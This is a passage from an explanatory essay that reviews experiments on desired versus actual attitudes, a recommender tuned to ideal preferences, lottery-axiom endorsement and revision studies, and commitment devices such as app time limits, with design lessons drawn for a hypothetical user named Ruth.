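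A footnote in the paper reports a harder test, in which the researchers added the actual attitude to the analysis. The gap still clearly predicted conflict in three of the five correlational studies, but the effect became borderline in the safe-sex study and disappeared in a second study of exercise. Even in the first Stanford sample, the figure fell from 0.58 to 0.24. Some of the apparent effect of wanting a different attitude was therefore an effect of the attitude people already had. The best evidence that the existing attitude doesn't explain the whole effect comes from the ten-topic study, where the researchers entered both ratings separately and found that conflict was greatest when the two pointed in opposite directions.

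They also tried to create gaps between the attitude people said they had and the one they said they wanted. They asked 90 people recruited online about a tax on junk food, and then gave them invented feedback on a personality test. Some read that people who shared their view tended to be independent thinkers who managed their lives well, and others read this about people who held a different view. The second group reported larger gaps (1.61 points against 0.59) and more conflict (3.60 against 2.18). This suggests that gaps cause conflict, although the data fit the reverse order about equally well. For someone designing an elicitation, it is worrying that a short paragraph of flattery was enough to widen the gap. If an app describes its novel readers as thoughtful people, its designers should expect more users to wish they read novels.

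Gaps also weaken the connection between liking something and planning to do it. Among 135 Stanford students and staff, each extra point of liking for exercise went with about half a day more of planned exercise in the following week. Each extra point of gap between how much people liked exercise and how much they wished they liked it reduced that increase by 0.16 of a day.

However, people's plans can differ from what they do. Across six experiments in *Consuming regardless of preference*, Yoon and Meyvis (2024) found that people expect to consume more of what they like more, but that how much they actually consume can be surprisingly insensitive to liking. Results about how much exercise people intend to do, or how many meals they expect to eat at McDonald's, may therefore partly reflect people's theories about themselves.

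### Does the second rating add anything?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the actual and desired ratings are two imperfect measures of a single attitude. Two imprecise thermometers in the same room give a better estimate together than either does alone, even though there is only one temperature. The 2017 paper raises this possibility. Because of it, we can't conclude much from a result such as the one for the ten topics, where students' ideal ratings were better than their actual ratings at predicting which articles they wanted to read.

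If the two ratings measured the same attitude, though, they should not predict opposite behavior. The coffee study tested whether they do. Students at the University at Buffalo thought they were testing a brand of coffee. They ordered sugar, sweetener or creamer for their cup, then rated how they felt about drinking coffee and how they would like to feel. The researchers expected people who already liked coffee to drink it plain, and people who wanted to like it to add things to it. With both ratings in the analysis, each extra point of actual liking was associated with about 0.25 fewer additives, and each extra point of desired liking with 0.3 more.

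This is the best evidence in the four studies that a desired attitude is separate from the actual one and has its own effect on behaviour, but it is not strong. The opposite effects appear only when both ratings are in the analysis, and neither rating on its own correlated much with the number of additives (−0.03 and 0.13). The researchers also left out the few people who ordered more than five additives, some of whom had complained that the result was far too sweet. With those people included, both effects fall just short of statistical significance. The researchers also weighed the cups, and desired liking did not predict how much people drank, except for a borderline effect among those most committed to liking coffee more.

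DeMarree and colleagues pooled all four studies and found a correlation of 0.19 between desired attitudes and the outcomes after controlling for actual attitudes. Desired attitudes therefore accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation, and most of the outcomes were themselves survey answers.

Desired attitudes may also predict how people's actual attitudes will change. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues had students read an interview with a fictional politician and rate her. The researchers then revealed that her politics matched or opposed the students' own. The students rated her again and said how they would like to feel about her. After reviewing their own earlier thoughts, with no new information, they rated her a third time. Each extra point of desired liking predicted a final rating 0.15 points higher among 324 Canadian students and 0.08 points higher among 700 American students,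 after controlling for both earlier ratings.

The thermometer worry applies here too, because a single item measured the students' attitude just before the final stage, and the desired rating may have compensated for that item's errors. The American result also disappeared when the researchers followed their plan to drop the 251 students who failed an attention check. Most of those students had left the check blank, and the result returned when the researchers dropped only those who had answered it incorrectly.

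### A recommender trained on ideal ratings

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of paired ratings. It studied what happens when a recommender uses what people would ideally want to read instead of what they actually want to read.

In a training study, 898 people saw 52 social media posts of news articles and answered two questions about each on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers set aside ten articles with large gaps between the actual and ideal ratings. For each of the ten, they trained one model to predict the actual rating and another to predict the ideal rating, using only people's read-now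 and save-for-later answers for the other 42 articles.

In the main study, 6,488 new participants answered the read-now and save-for-later questions about those 42 posts, and the models predicted their ratings of the ten articles they had not seen. One group then received the article with the highest predicted actual rating, another received the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, and a third received a random article. Both tailored recommendations beat the random one on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the models picked two different articles. If the three groups were about equal in size, the models picked the same article for roughly two in five people, even though the researchers had chosen the ten articles for their large gaps between the two ratings.

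Scores in the table are averages on seven-point scales unless marked otherwise.

| Outcome | Article chosen by actual rating | Article chosen by ideal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Expected it to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
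| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The researchers registered 11 predictions in advance, and ten came true. The other failed because people who received the actual-rating article were no more likely to say they would read similar articles in future.

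For the choice in the first row, participants had to choose between the recommended article and one picked at random from the set of ten. Of those whose recommendation was based on their ideal preferences, 60 percent chose the random article. Everyone then read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so that the later ratings would not come only from people who had been keen on it.

#### How the comparison was set up

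The two recommenders differed more on ideal ratings than on actual ones. The researchers compared them using people in the training study for whom the models would have picked different articles. The actual-rating article won by only 4.4 points out of 100 on how much people actually wanted to read it, while the ideal-rating article won by 14.8 points on how much they ideally wanted to. Readers of the ideal-rating article therefore gave up rather little of what they actually wanted and got much more of what they ideally wanted. The loss of enjoyment could be greater than half a point in a feed where actual and ideal preferences conflict more sharply, as they do with Ruth's clips and novel.

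It is also unclear how much the result depends on each person's own ideals. Personalising the ideal recommendation raised people's ideal ratings by 3.2 points over giving everyone the article with the highest average ideal rating. For actual ratings, the benefit was 6.6 points. People seem to have agreed more about what they would ideally read than about what they wanted to read. For example, the ideal-based model favoured an article of personal finance tips, and the actual-based model a paternity scandal. A group given the article with the highest average ideal rating would have shown whether people were responding to their own ideals or just to something respectable, but the only untailored group received random articles.

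#### Agreement between similar questions

A more basic problem is that most of the outcomes favouring the ideal-based recommender are close in meaning to the ideal rating. Someone who says they would ideally read the finance tips probably thinks that finance tips are good for people like them. If so, they will also tend to say that the tips made them better off, that the time was well spent, and that a company recommending them means well. All four answers could come from that one belief, and they would agree even if the tips taught the reader nothing.

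The before-and-after ratings give some support to this interpretation. Before opening an article, the ideal-based group scored 0.69 points higher on expecting to be better off. After reading it, the group scored 0.71 points higher on feeling better off. People may have forecast the benefits accurately, but we would also expect these numbers if they judged the article by its headline and reading it changed nothing. The other article scored higher on liking and enjoyment, which are further in meaning from the ideal rating.

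Willingness to pay and willingness to use the service again are better evidence, because people can think an article worthy without wanting to pay for more like it. Both measures favoured the ideal-based recommender, but only slightly, and both questions were hypothetical. Almost half the people in a pilot study said they would pay nothing. Naming a price may also make people think more deliberately, which would favour the finance tips regardless of their actual value.

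An experiment in Schleef's *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (2026) gives separate reason to doubt that such payments track value closely. One algorithm ranked options by each subject's measured attitude to risk, and subjects would pay only 15 cents more for each extra dollar they stood to gain from it. In a later version of the paper, Schleef concludes that willingness to pay reflects things other than the algorithm's value to the consumer.

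#### What a behavioural outcome would add

Khambatta and colleagues measured one behavioural outcome, the choice of article, and it went against the ideal-based recommender. That doesn't refute the ideal ratings, which are meant to capture something that clicks miss. A more useful outcome would be an action that people take at some distance from the temptation, and that they wouldn't take merely because they believe certain articles are worthy. For example, after two weeks with each kind of feed, participants could choose which to keep for the next month. Researchers could also record who came back without a reminder, or who paid with their own money, since having to spend money makes an insincere answer less likely. If people praised the ideal-based feed but then abandoned it, their praise would look like a product of the question's wording.

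A recent field study partly takes this approach. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension that asks YouTube Shorts users what they would like to see more or less of, then changes their feed accordingly. For ten days, 15 people used either the full extension or a simpler version in which they set preferences and updated the feed themselves. Wanted videos made up 49.3 percent of the feed and 58.7 percent of viewing time with the full extension, compared with 20.3 and 21.0 percent with the simpler version.

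Most of the difference in viewing follows from what the extension showed people, so it doesn't prove that they preferred the new feed. Still, they could have skipped the videos they had asked for, but those videos made up a larger share of their viewing time than of the feed. At least for these few users, the videos they said they wanted could hold their attention once shown. The study did not use paired ratings, so it supports asking people what they want to see, but not subtracting one rating from another.

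## Asking people to endorse a rule, then showing them where they broke it

Ruth's ratings show that she would like to want the clips less, but they don't show what she thinks should happen on any given night. She could instead endorse a rule, such as "On school nights, the novel comes first." A rule covers many choices, so the app can compare it with what she did. If the app showed her that she had broken the rule on seven of the last ten school nights, she might wish she had kept to it or decide it was too strict. She might also still favour the rule and still be content with how she spent those seven nights.

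Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a method like this to find out whether people see breaking a rule as a mistake. Their rules, which economists call axioms, were about lotteries, meaning gambles with stated prizes and odds. Standard theory expects a rational person's choices to satisfy these axioms. Wanting to satisfy an axiom is a kind of meta-preference, but it concerns how a person's choices fit together, and someone could satisfy every axiom while wanting things they would rather not want. The results therefore apply to Ruth's evenings only by analogy. With lotteries, though, researchers can tell exactly when someone has broken a rule, and can pay people according to their answers.

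### Three rules and how people break them

Transitivity requires anyone who chooses X over Y and Y over Z to choose X over Z. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of three lotteries that tempt people to break this rule. A single random draw determines which column pays out.

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
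| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who dreads regret may choose Y over X, because X could leave them with €5 when Y would have paid €14. They may choose Z over Y, because Y could leave them with €3 when Z would have paid €9. But they may also choose X over Z, because Z could leave them with €9 when X would have paid €24, which makes their choices circular. In an earlier experiment that Herweg and colleagues cite, with prizes half as large and in pounds, 21 of 100 people chose this way. The standard objection is that such a person would pay a little to swap X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X, and end up with X again and less money.

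Another rule, dominance, requires people to choose a lottery that gives them at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money, and a better chance of reaching some amount. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it with this pair:

- Lottery A pays $2 with a 10% chance, $16 with a 5% chance and $19 with an 85% chance.
- Lottery B pays $2 with a 5% chance, $3 with a 5% chance and $19 with a 90% chance.

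B dominates A, because we can turn A into B by raising the prize from $2 to $3 for half of the 10% chance, and from $16 to $19 for the 5% chance. A looks better when the two are compared line by line, since $16 beats $3 and the other prizes match.

Independence is harder to grasp. It requires anyone who prefers one lottery to another to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with a third lottery. Suppose someone prefers $10 for certain to an 80% chance of $13.50. If they then have only a one-in-four chance of playing the lottery they choose, and otherwise get nothing, the options become a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. Independence requires them to still prefer the $10 option. Many people switch, and they can defend this by saying that they value certainty, which neither of the new options offers.

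### Endorsing, choosing and revising

Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment had 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, and three stages.

1. **Endorsing rules.** Subjects saw 18 rules, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each one, they said whether they wanted the rule to decide for them or would rather choose for themselves. Six of the rules were axioms. Six were control items that reversed the axioms, such as "If A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A". The other six were meaningless rules that made the pairs harder to spot.
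2. **Choosing lotteries.** Subjects made 33 choices between lotteries. The researchers had modelled these on earlier studies in which people often broke the axioms.
3. **Revising.** The computer showed subjects the conflicts between their choices and the rules they had endorsed, including any control items, and explained what following the rule would have meant. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

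One randomly chosen decision determined each subject's pay. If that decision was whether to endorse a rule, and the subject had endorsed it, the computer applied the rule to new lotteries and paid out the result. If the subject had declined the rule, they made the new choice themselves. Endorsing a bad rule could therefore lose the subject money. Since people generally dislike having others choose for them, Nielsen and Rehbeck regard this as a demanding test of whether someone wants a rule. But they acknowledge that someone who agrees with a rule and trusts themselves to follow it has little reason to hand over the decision, so declining a rule doesn't always mean rejecting it.

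Subjects endorsed the axioms about 85 percent of the time and the control items about 10 percent of the time. Nearly two thirds never endorsed a control item, so they weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw. But endorsing an axiom did not help predict whether a subject would follow it. Those who had endorsed an axiom broke it at 30 percent of opportunities, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

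The table covers the cases in which people broke an axiom they had endorsed. The last three columns give the percentage of those violations with each outcome. They leave out a few cases in which people did something else, such as changing their choices in a way that still broke the axiom.

| Axiom | Endorsed it | Endorsed its control item | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
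|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives (if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B) | 83% | 12% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency (choose the same way when the same pair comes up again) | 85% | 5% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence (ignore any part that two lotteries share) | 82% | 15% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
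| Dominance | 90% | 9% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | about 85% | about 10% | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding both the rule and their choice. By that definition, they conclude that about half of the violations were mistakes. The control items again support their conclusion. When people resolved a conflict between a choice and an axiom, they changed the choice and kept the axiom 79 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for control items.

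The average covers very different kinds of violation. Of the 41 violations of transitivity, 32 came from a list of choices between one risky lottery and sure amounts from $14 to $16.50. To break the rule, subjects had to switch back and forth, for example by taking $14.50 over the lottery but the lottery over $15. Hardly anyone would defend that, so it isn't surprising that people usually corrected it. Violations that come from regret over X, Y and Z are easier to defend.

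Dominance is the strangest case, because it was the most popular rule and the one people were least likely to follow on reflection. With the pair of lotteries above, 55 people who had endorsed dominance chose the worse lottery. After seeing the conflict, 18 switched to the better one, 12 dropped the rule, and 25 kept both the rule and their choice. It is hard to believe those 25 had a considered preference for the worse lottery. They probably hadn't understood the explanation, which relied on a diagram of lotteries mixed in different proportions.

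The instructions may also have made participants more likely to endorse the axioms. One practice example was a rule that anyone who prefers black to grey should prefer a mixture of black and grey to plain grey, with the comment "Many people would find this to be a desirable rule." The example wasn't one of the tested rules, but it closely resembles the diagram for dominance.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online version with 500 people and only the independence axiom. Endorsement fell to 75 percent for the axiom and rose to 25 percent for its control item. People changed their lottery choices in 31 percent of cases where they had violated the axiom, and at the same rate where they had violated the control item. The changes after axiom violations could therefore just as well reflect a general willingness to follow whichever rule was on the screen as respect for independence.

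Subjects who scored below average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers changed their choices to fit the axiom about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36 versus 17 percent). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest the lower scorers may have felt more strongly about the axiom, or used it to settle choices they found difficult. The lower scorers may also have been more willing to defer to the axiom.

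### A version in which violations look reasonable

Herweg and colleagues suspected that this design had favoured the axioms. Absurd control items could make the axioms look sensible by comparison, and the screen gave no reason why anyone might want to break them. Many of the lotteries worked "akin to optical illusions", as the dominance pair does, so the violations were likely to be mistakes. Only people who had endorsed a rule and then broken it could revise, so the data left out anyone who had declined to endorse a rule and broken it deliberately.

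Their own experiment, at the University of Bonn, covered dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence, with no control items. They called the rules "choice assistants", partly because they worried that German students would feel obliged to obey a "rule". They chose lotteries that gave people a reason, usually avoiding regret, to break the axioms, and showed what both options would pay on the same draw. In the last stage, everyone reviewed all their choices, one axiom at a time, whether or not there was a conflict.

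Without control items, people endorsed the four axioms 61 percent of the time on average, from 83 percent for dominance to 40 percent for branch independence. Again, people who endorsed an axiom were no less likely to break it (41 percent did so at least once, compared with 39 percent of those who declined it).

Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the person changed their choices to fit the axiom and ended up endorsing it, and as intentional if the person kept breaking the axiom and ended up not endorsing it. With 237 people and four axioms, there were 948 cases. In 59 percent, the person didn't break the axiom, and another 16 percent were ambiguous. Of the remaining 240 cases, about 70 percent were intentional. The intentional share was 45 percent for dominance, 73 percent for transitivity, 75 percent for consistency and 91 percent for branch independence.

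The classification favors counting violations as intentional, which weakens the apparent reversal of the earlier result. Only 29 percent of the intentional violations involved a change of mind about the axiom. In the others, people had declined the axiom from the start and could count as intentional violators by changing nothing in the last stage. They counted as mistaken only if they went back and changed their choices. Some may have declined the axiom only because they preferred to decide for themselves.

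When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had endorsed an axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. It fell to 13 percent for dominance and to between 43 and 63 percent for the other three axioms, where neither intentional violations nor mistakes were a significant majority.

Which group to count depends on what the researcher wants to know. Herweg and colleagues wanted to know whether axioms deserve to be treated as norms of rational choice, so people who reject them outright are relevant. Those people are less relevant to a designer who wants to know whether someone's behaviour diverges from what they endorse. If Ruth never wanted the novel to come first, she isn't breaking her own rule when she spends a night watching clips.

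### Arguments, and an attempt at replication

Researchers can also confront people by arguing with them. Herweg and colleagues describe two studies in which Humphrey and Kruse (2024 and 2025) challenged people's earlier choices with statements about the particular situation. These statements also brought out possible motives for breaking the independence axiom. People could then revise their choices, but they often kept them. The studies were about the principle behind the axiom, which the statistician Leonard Savage had defended, and they confirmed a result that Slovic and Tversky obtained in 1974 with only 29 people and hypothetical choices.

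These findings need not contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck's, because independence was one of the axioms their subjects were least willing to restore. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) make this point in *Reconsidering mistakes*, a study that began at the Grenoble Replication Games, where researchers check published results. They reproduced all the main figures from the original data, then reanalysed the data one axiom at a time, allowing for repeated observations of the same people and different numbers of lotteries per axiom.

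People endorsed all six axioms at high rates, but their endorsement did not predict compliance for any of them. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only two axioms that people were significantly more likely to revise in favour of than the matching control item. Bayle and colleagues suggest that the others are harder to understand. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve mixtures of lotteries, and people may not recognise a violation even when shown one. If so, a failure to revise can't show that people reject the rule, although Bayle and colleagues also propose that people may reject independence.

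Their explanation doesn't fit Consistency, which is arguably the simplest rule of all. The likelier problem is a lack of data, since so few people endorsed the control item for Consistency that there were only seven violations of it for comparison. People changed their choices in 79 percent of violations of Consistency itself, which hardly suggests that they were indifferent to it. Control items guard against people agreeing with everything, but the more absurd the items are, the fewer people endorse them and the less researchers can learn from how people revise.

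Bayle and colleagues also collected data online from 451 Americans, using only the axiom about irrelevant alternatives. This time 78 percent endorsed the axiom, and 51 percent endorsed its opposite. Those who endorsed the axiom broke it about as often as those who didn't (18 and 19 percent). After seeing their violations, people changed an average of 21 percent of them to fit the axiom, compared with 7 percent for the control item. The result went in the same direction as the original, but people left most violations unchanged. The 78 percent is much weaker evidence than it would have been in the original laboratory study, because half the online sample wanted a nonsensical rule to choose for them.

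### Comparing two choices without stating a rule

Researchers can also show people an inconsistency without first asking them to endorse a rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students saw essentially the same decision in several forms. One form might show a 50 percent chance of reaching a second gamble, which had a 50 percent chance of paying a given income. Another would show a 25 percent chance of that income.

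If a student chose differently in the two forms, the computer displayed both choices and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different answers. Students could change one answer to match the other, change both, or keep them as they were. The researchers also included many pairs that already matched, as placebos. The 237 students who came back for another session two to four weeks later revised 46 percent of the inconsistent pairs to make them match, but altered only 1.9 percent of the placebos. Being asked to reconsider was not enough to make them change their answers.

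By the end of the second session, these students' inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible, and their violations of transitivity had fallen from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. But they broke one principle about as often at the end (14.2 percent of the time) as at the start (13.9 percent). It required a choice at age 50 to be the same whether or not the person had turned down a safe investment at 35 to get there. If pressure to be consistent explained all the revisions, we would expect violations of this principle to fall too, unless students found it harder to see what it required. Some students may have thought that what they had given up should affect what they did next.

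Benjamin and colleagues assume, citing Railton among others, that reconsidered choices come closer to what people would want with full deliberation and no errors of reasoning. But their procedure corrects for much less than Railton's. It shows people where their choices are inconsistent but gives them few new facts. Lonnie, Railton's dehydrated traveller, could have passed every test of consistency and still craved milk.

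They looked for signs that the revised choices reflected something stable. If students were only tidying up their answers, there would be no reason to expect the revised answers to agree from one session to the next. The proportion of choices that matched across sessions rose from 68.1 percent before revision to 72.2 percent after it. This small improvement is some evidence that students were moving towards preferences they would still have weeks later.

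When students revised their choices, they said in 46 percent of cases that they had made a mistake the first time, and in another 38 percent that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both replies as support for the principle behind the revision. But the second reply also fits Kanwal and Tran's view that eliciting a preference helps to shape it. A student who gives that reply may sincerely endorse the new choice, but it would be wrong to say they had wanted it all along.

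### Which design choices move the result

No experiment has varied all these features separately, so we can't fully explain why the results differ. The choice of whose violations to count has the clearest effect, because Herweg and colleagues could change it without changing anything else. Changing it moved the intentional share by about 30 points.

The choice of lotteries also matters. Among Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects who endorsed dominance, 85 percent broke it at least once in four tries. Herweg and colleagues gave 112 further people dominance lotteries of their own, shown as a plain list of prizes and odds, and nobody broke it. For the other three axioms, the plain list left the share of intentional violations about as high as before, at between 71 and 87 percent. Herweg and colleagues had expected people to break axioms on purpose more often when the display made regret visible. This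 result suggests that the display was not the main reason for their findings. Someone adapting the method should pay more attention to which violations they show people than to the layout.

The effect of control items is less certain. Herweg and colleagues think that control items inflate endorsement, but when they removed them, they also changed the wording and most of the diagrams. Only the transitivity diagram was identical in both experiments, and 83 percent of people endorsed it at Ohio State, compared with 68 percent in Bonn. Control items could explain at most part of that difference, since the name "choice assistant" and the change of country may have contributed too. Without control items, nobody can tell how many of the 68 percent would have agreed to anything. Giving control items to a random half of the sample would show how often people agree with nonsense and whether seeing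 nonsense makes the serious rules more attractive.

Benjamin and colleagues think that stating a rule explicitly can itself be persuasive, because its simplicity is "seductive" and people don't see the reasons for breaking it. Their own procedure avoids this, but they admit that its wording had a smaller flaw. The screen told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another in a different question, and "but" hints at an error. They recommend "and" instead. An app that told Ruth "You said the novel comes first, but you watched clips on seven nights" would have the same flaw.

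### When people leave the conflict unresolved

Just over a third of the violations in Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment ended with the person still endorsing the rule and still choosing against it. Herweg and colleagues classed such cases as ambiguous. People can have several reasons for leaving a conflict alone, and some of those reasons are informative, so these cases aren't all failures of the method.

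Tiredness may be one reason people leave conflicts unresolved. In the main experiment, subjects left 31 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise for a given axiom and 40 percent at their last, a difference that could be chance. In another version, where subjects had to pay $1 to decide for themselves, they endorsed more rules and so faced more conflicts. The share they left unresolved rose from 33 to 65 percent. If an app confronted Ruth with all seven nights in a row, she would probably give considered replies about only the first one or two.

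Others may not understand the conflict, as seems likely with dominance, or may not care which option they get. Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had kept different answers to what was meant to be the same question. In 57 percent of cases the students said the situations really were different, and in 25 percent they said some of the options were equally good. Some students made circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and then declined to rank the options. Their most common explanation, at 46 percent, was that they didn't know what they preferred. Only 15 percent said the options were all equally good.

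People may also want a rule in general and an exception in a particular case. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite the decision theorists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, who argue that such conflicts are natural and that people can settle some in favour of the rule and others in favour of the choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment allowed for this by presenting each violation separately. Herweg and colleagues showed all the choices related to an axiom on one screen, which makes a pattern easier to see but may make an exception harder to express.

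Ruth's app could do both. It could show her the seven nights together, then ask about two or three of them and offer answers to choose from: "I slipped", "That night was different", "I don't mind either way" and "I don't know". Suppose she says that two of the nights followed parents' evenings, when she was too tired to read. The rule she endorses then has an exception she hadn't thought to mention, and the app would be wrong to count those nights against her. If she doesn't mind either way, or doesn't know, the app has no good reason to start hiding clips. If she keeps the rule, calls the other five nights slips and does the same again a month later, she has given fairly good evidence that she wants help keeping it, although so far she hasn't had to give anything up to say so.

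## Making the answer cost something

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't committed to anything. Ruth's support for her rule about school nights is cheap talk. She may well mean it, but she could give the same answer to sound sensible or to finish the survey. If the app offers to lock itself at eleven and she accepts, she gives up something she expects to want later that evening, so her acceptance is harder to explain as politeness.

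In the earlier numerical example, stopping at eleven was worth 1 unit to Ruth at lunchtime and −1 at eleven. If she foresees the change, she should be willing at lunchtime to pay up to 1 unit for a lock that she can't undo. A colleague whose preference stays the same all day has no use for the lock, because he will stop at eleven if he wants to. Economists therefore treat demand for a commitment device as a sign that people expect to act against their current wishes.

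A lock turns a meta-preference into a choice that researchers can observe, but Ruth could accept the lock and still be happy that she likes clips.

Researchers can give an answer consequences by offering people a time limit, which takes away some of their freedom to change their minds, or a deposit, which they lose only if they fail to do what they said they would. Researchers can also ask how much people would pay to be restricted, or how much money they would turn down to keep an existing restriction. This produces an amount instead of a yes or no, so it can separate people who badly want help from those who are mildly curious.

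### Time limits on social media

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) report the most thorough test of limits. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that gave no hint the study was about phone use. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time, including an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

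The researchers then made two offers, each to a separately randomised part of the sample:

- **The limit tool.** Sixty percent of participants could set a daily time limit for any app on their phone. Changes took effect the next day. When time ran out, some people could get more after a delay of up to 20 minutes, while others could not get more at all. The survey asked people what limits they would like and encouraged them to set those limits, but nobody had to.
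- **The bonus.** A quarter of participants could earn $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use of the six apps over three weeks, up to $150. That comes to $2.50 for each hour not spent on them. They knew about the bonus three weeks before it started.

The limit tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, or 16 percent. About 89 percent of those who had the tool set at least one limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks, well after the final survey. The limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day if people had obeyed them strictly, but they often gave themselves more time. People spent about half of the 22 minutes on other phone apps instead.

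The bonus had a larger effect while it lasted, reducing use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, people who had received the bonus still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others for the first three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit.

Accepting money to use an app less doesn't show that someone wants to want it less, since they may just want the money. The researchers also asked people to choose between the bonus and various fixed payments. Someone who doesn't want outside pressure should value the bonus at less than they expect to earn from it, because they have to give up some screen time to earn it. Yet 24 percent said they had valued the bonus more highly to give themselves an incentive, even though doing so might mean a smaller payment.

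People with the limit tool made a similar choice between keeping it for three more weeks and receiving money. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep it. About 58 percent would give up some money, and 20 percent would give up more than $10. Others who had used the tool when it was free would not give up any money for it.

The answers participants gave before the experiment, when nothing was at stake, don't match this behaviour well. Only 23 percent had said they were moderately or very interested in setting limits, and 42 percent had said they used their phones the right amount. Since 89 percent of those with the tool went on to set binding limits, at least three in ten must have done so after saying their phone use was about right or too low. Some may have wanted less Facebook and more of something else. Others may have set limits because the survey had just guided them through it,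 and Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had less effect without that help.

### Where the figure of 31 percent comes from

Using a model that combines the results of the two offers, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of people's use of the six apps.

1. The bonus put a price of $2.50 an hour on using the apps, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, it would take a price of about $2.68 an hour to cut use by a full hour a day.
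2. In its first three weeks, the limit tool cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. A price of $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect (2.68 × 24.3/60), so the researchers take $1.09 an hour as the strength of the temptation.
3. Habit makes the long-run effect larger. From the way the effect of the bonus faded, they estimate that each extra minute a day over three weeks adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and so on, for a total of about 0.49.
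4. If temptation disappeared for good, use would fall by the original 24.3 minutes and by a further 0.49 of a minute for every minute of the total fall. The total is therefore 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31 percent of 153.

The last two steps are the least secure. If habit worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits would have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded faster than their habits did. On the other hand, they assume that the limits removed all temptation, which is cautious given how often people granted themselves more time. Most of their alternative assumptions give a figure above 31 percent. The participants were also volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, when 88 percent said they were using their phones more than usual.

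The model defines a self-control problem as consuming more than one would have chosen in advance, so the 31 percent figure also doesn't measure how much of their use people disapprove of. It treats Ruth's plans at lunchtime as the standard for judging her use at eleven at night. If she thinks those plans are priggish, she would defend some of the time counted in the 31 percent.

Participants' later answers are some evidence that most of them were not being priggish. The limit tool reduced the change people wanted to make in their phone use by about 5 percentage points, and the bonus reduced it by about 9. Both groups also reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep over their phones. The effects on an index of such survey answers were two to three times as large among people who had said at the start that they wanted to cut down. The limits had no clear effect on a broader measure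 of well-being.

### Smokers who say they want to quit

There are good figures both for what smokers say they want and for what they do when acting on it takes effort. According to *Adult Smoking Cessation*, an analysis of a national health survey, 67.7 percent of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. About 53.3 percent had tried in the past year, and 8.8 percent had recently succeeded.

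Stronger wording produces lower figures. *Associations of Cannabis Use, High-Risk Alcohol Use, and Depressive Symptomology with Motivation* covers 7,044 daily smokers in Australia, Canada, England and the United States in 2020, of whom 33.1 percent wanted to quit "a lot". The American figure was 34.5 percent, about half the share who told the national survey that they wanted to quit at all. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, because one covered only daily smokers, but many people who say they want to quit clearly don't want it very much.

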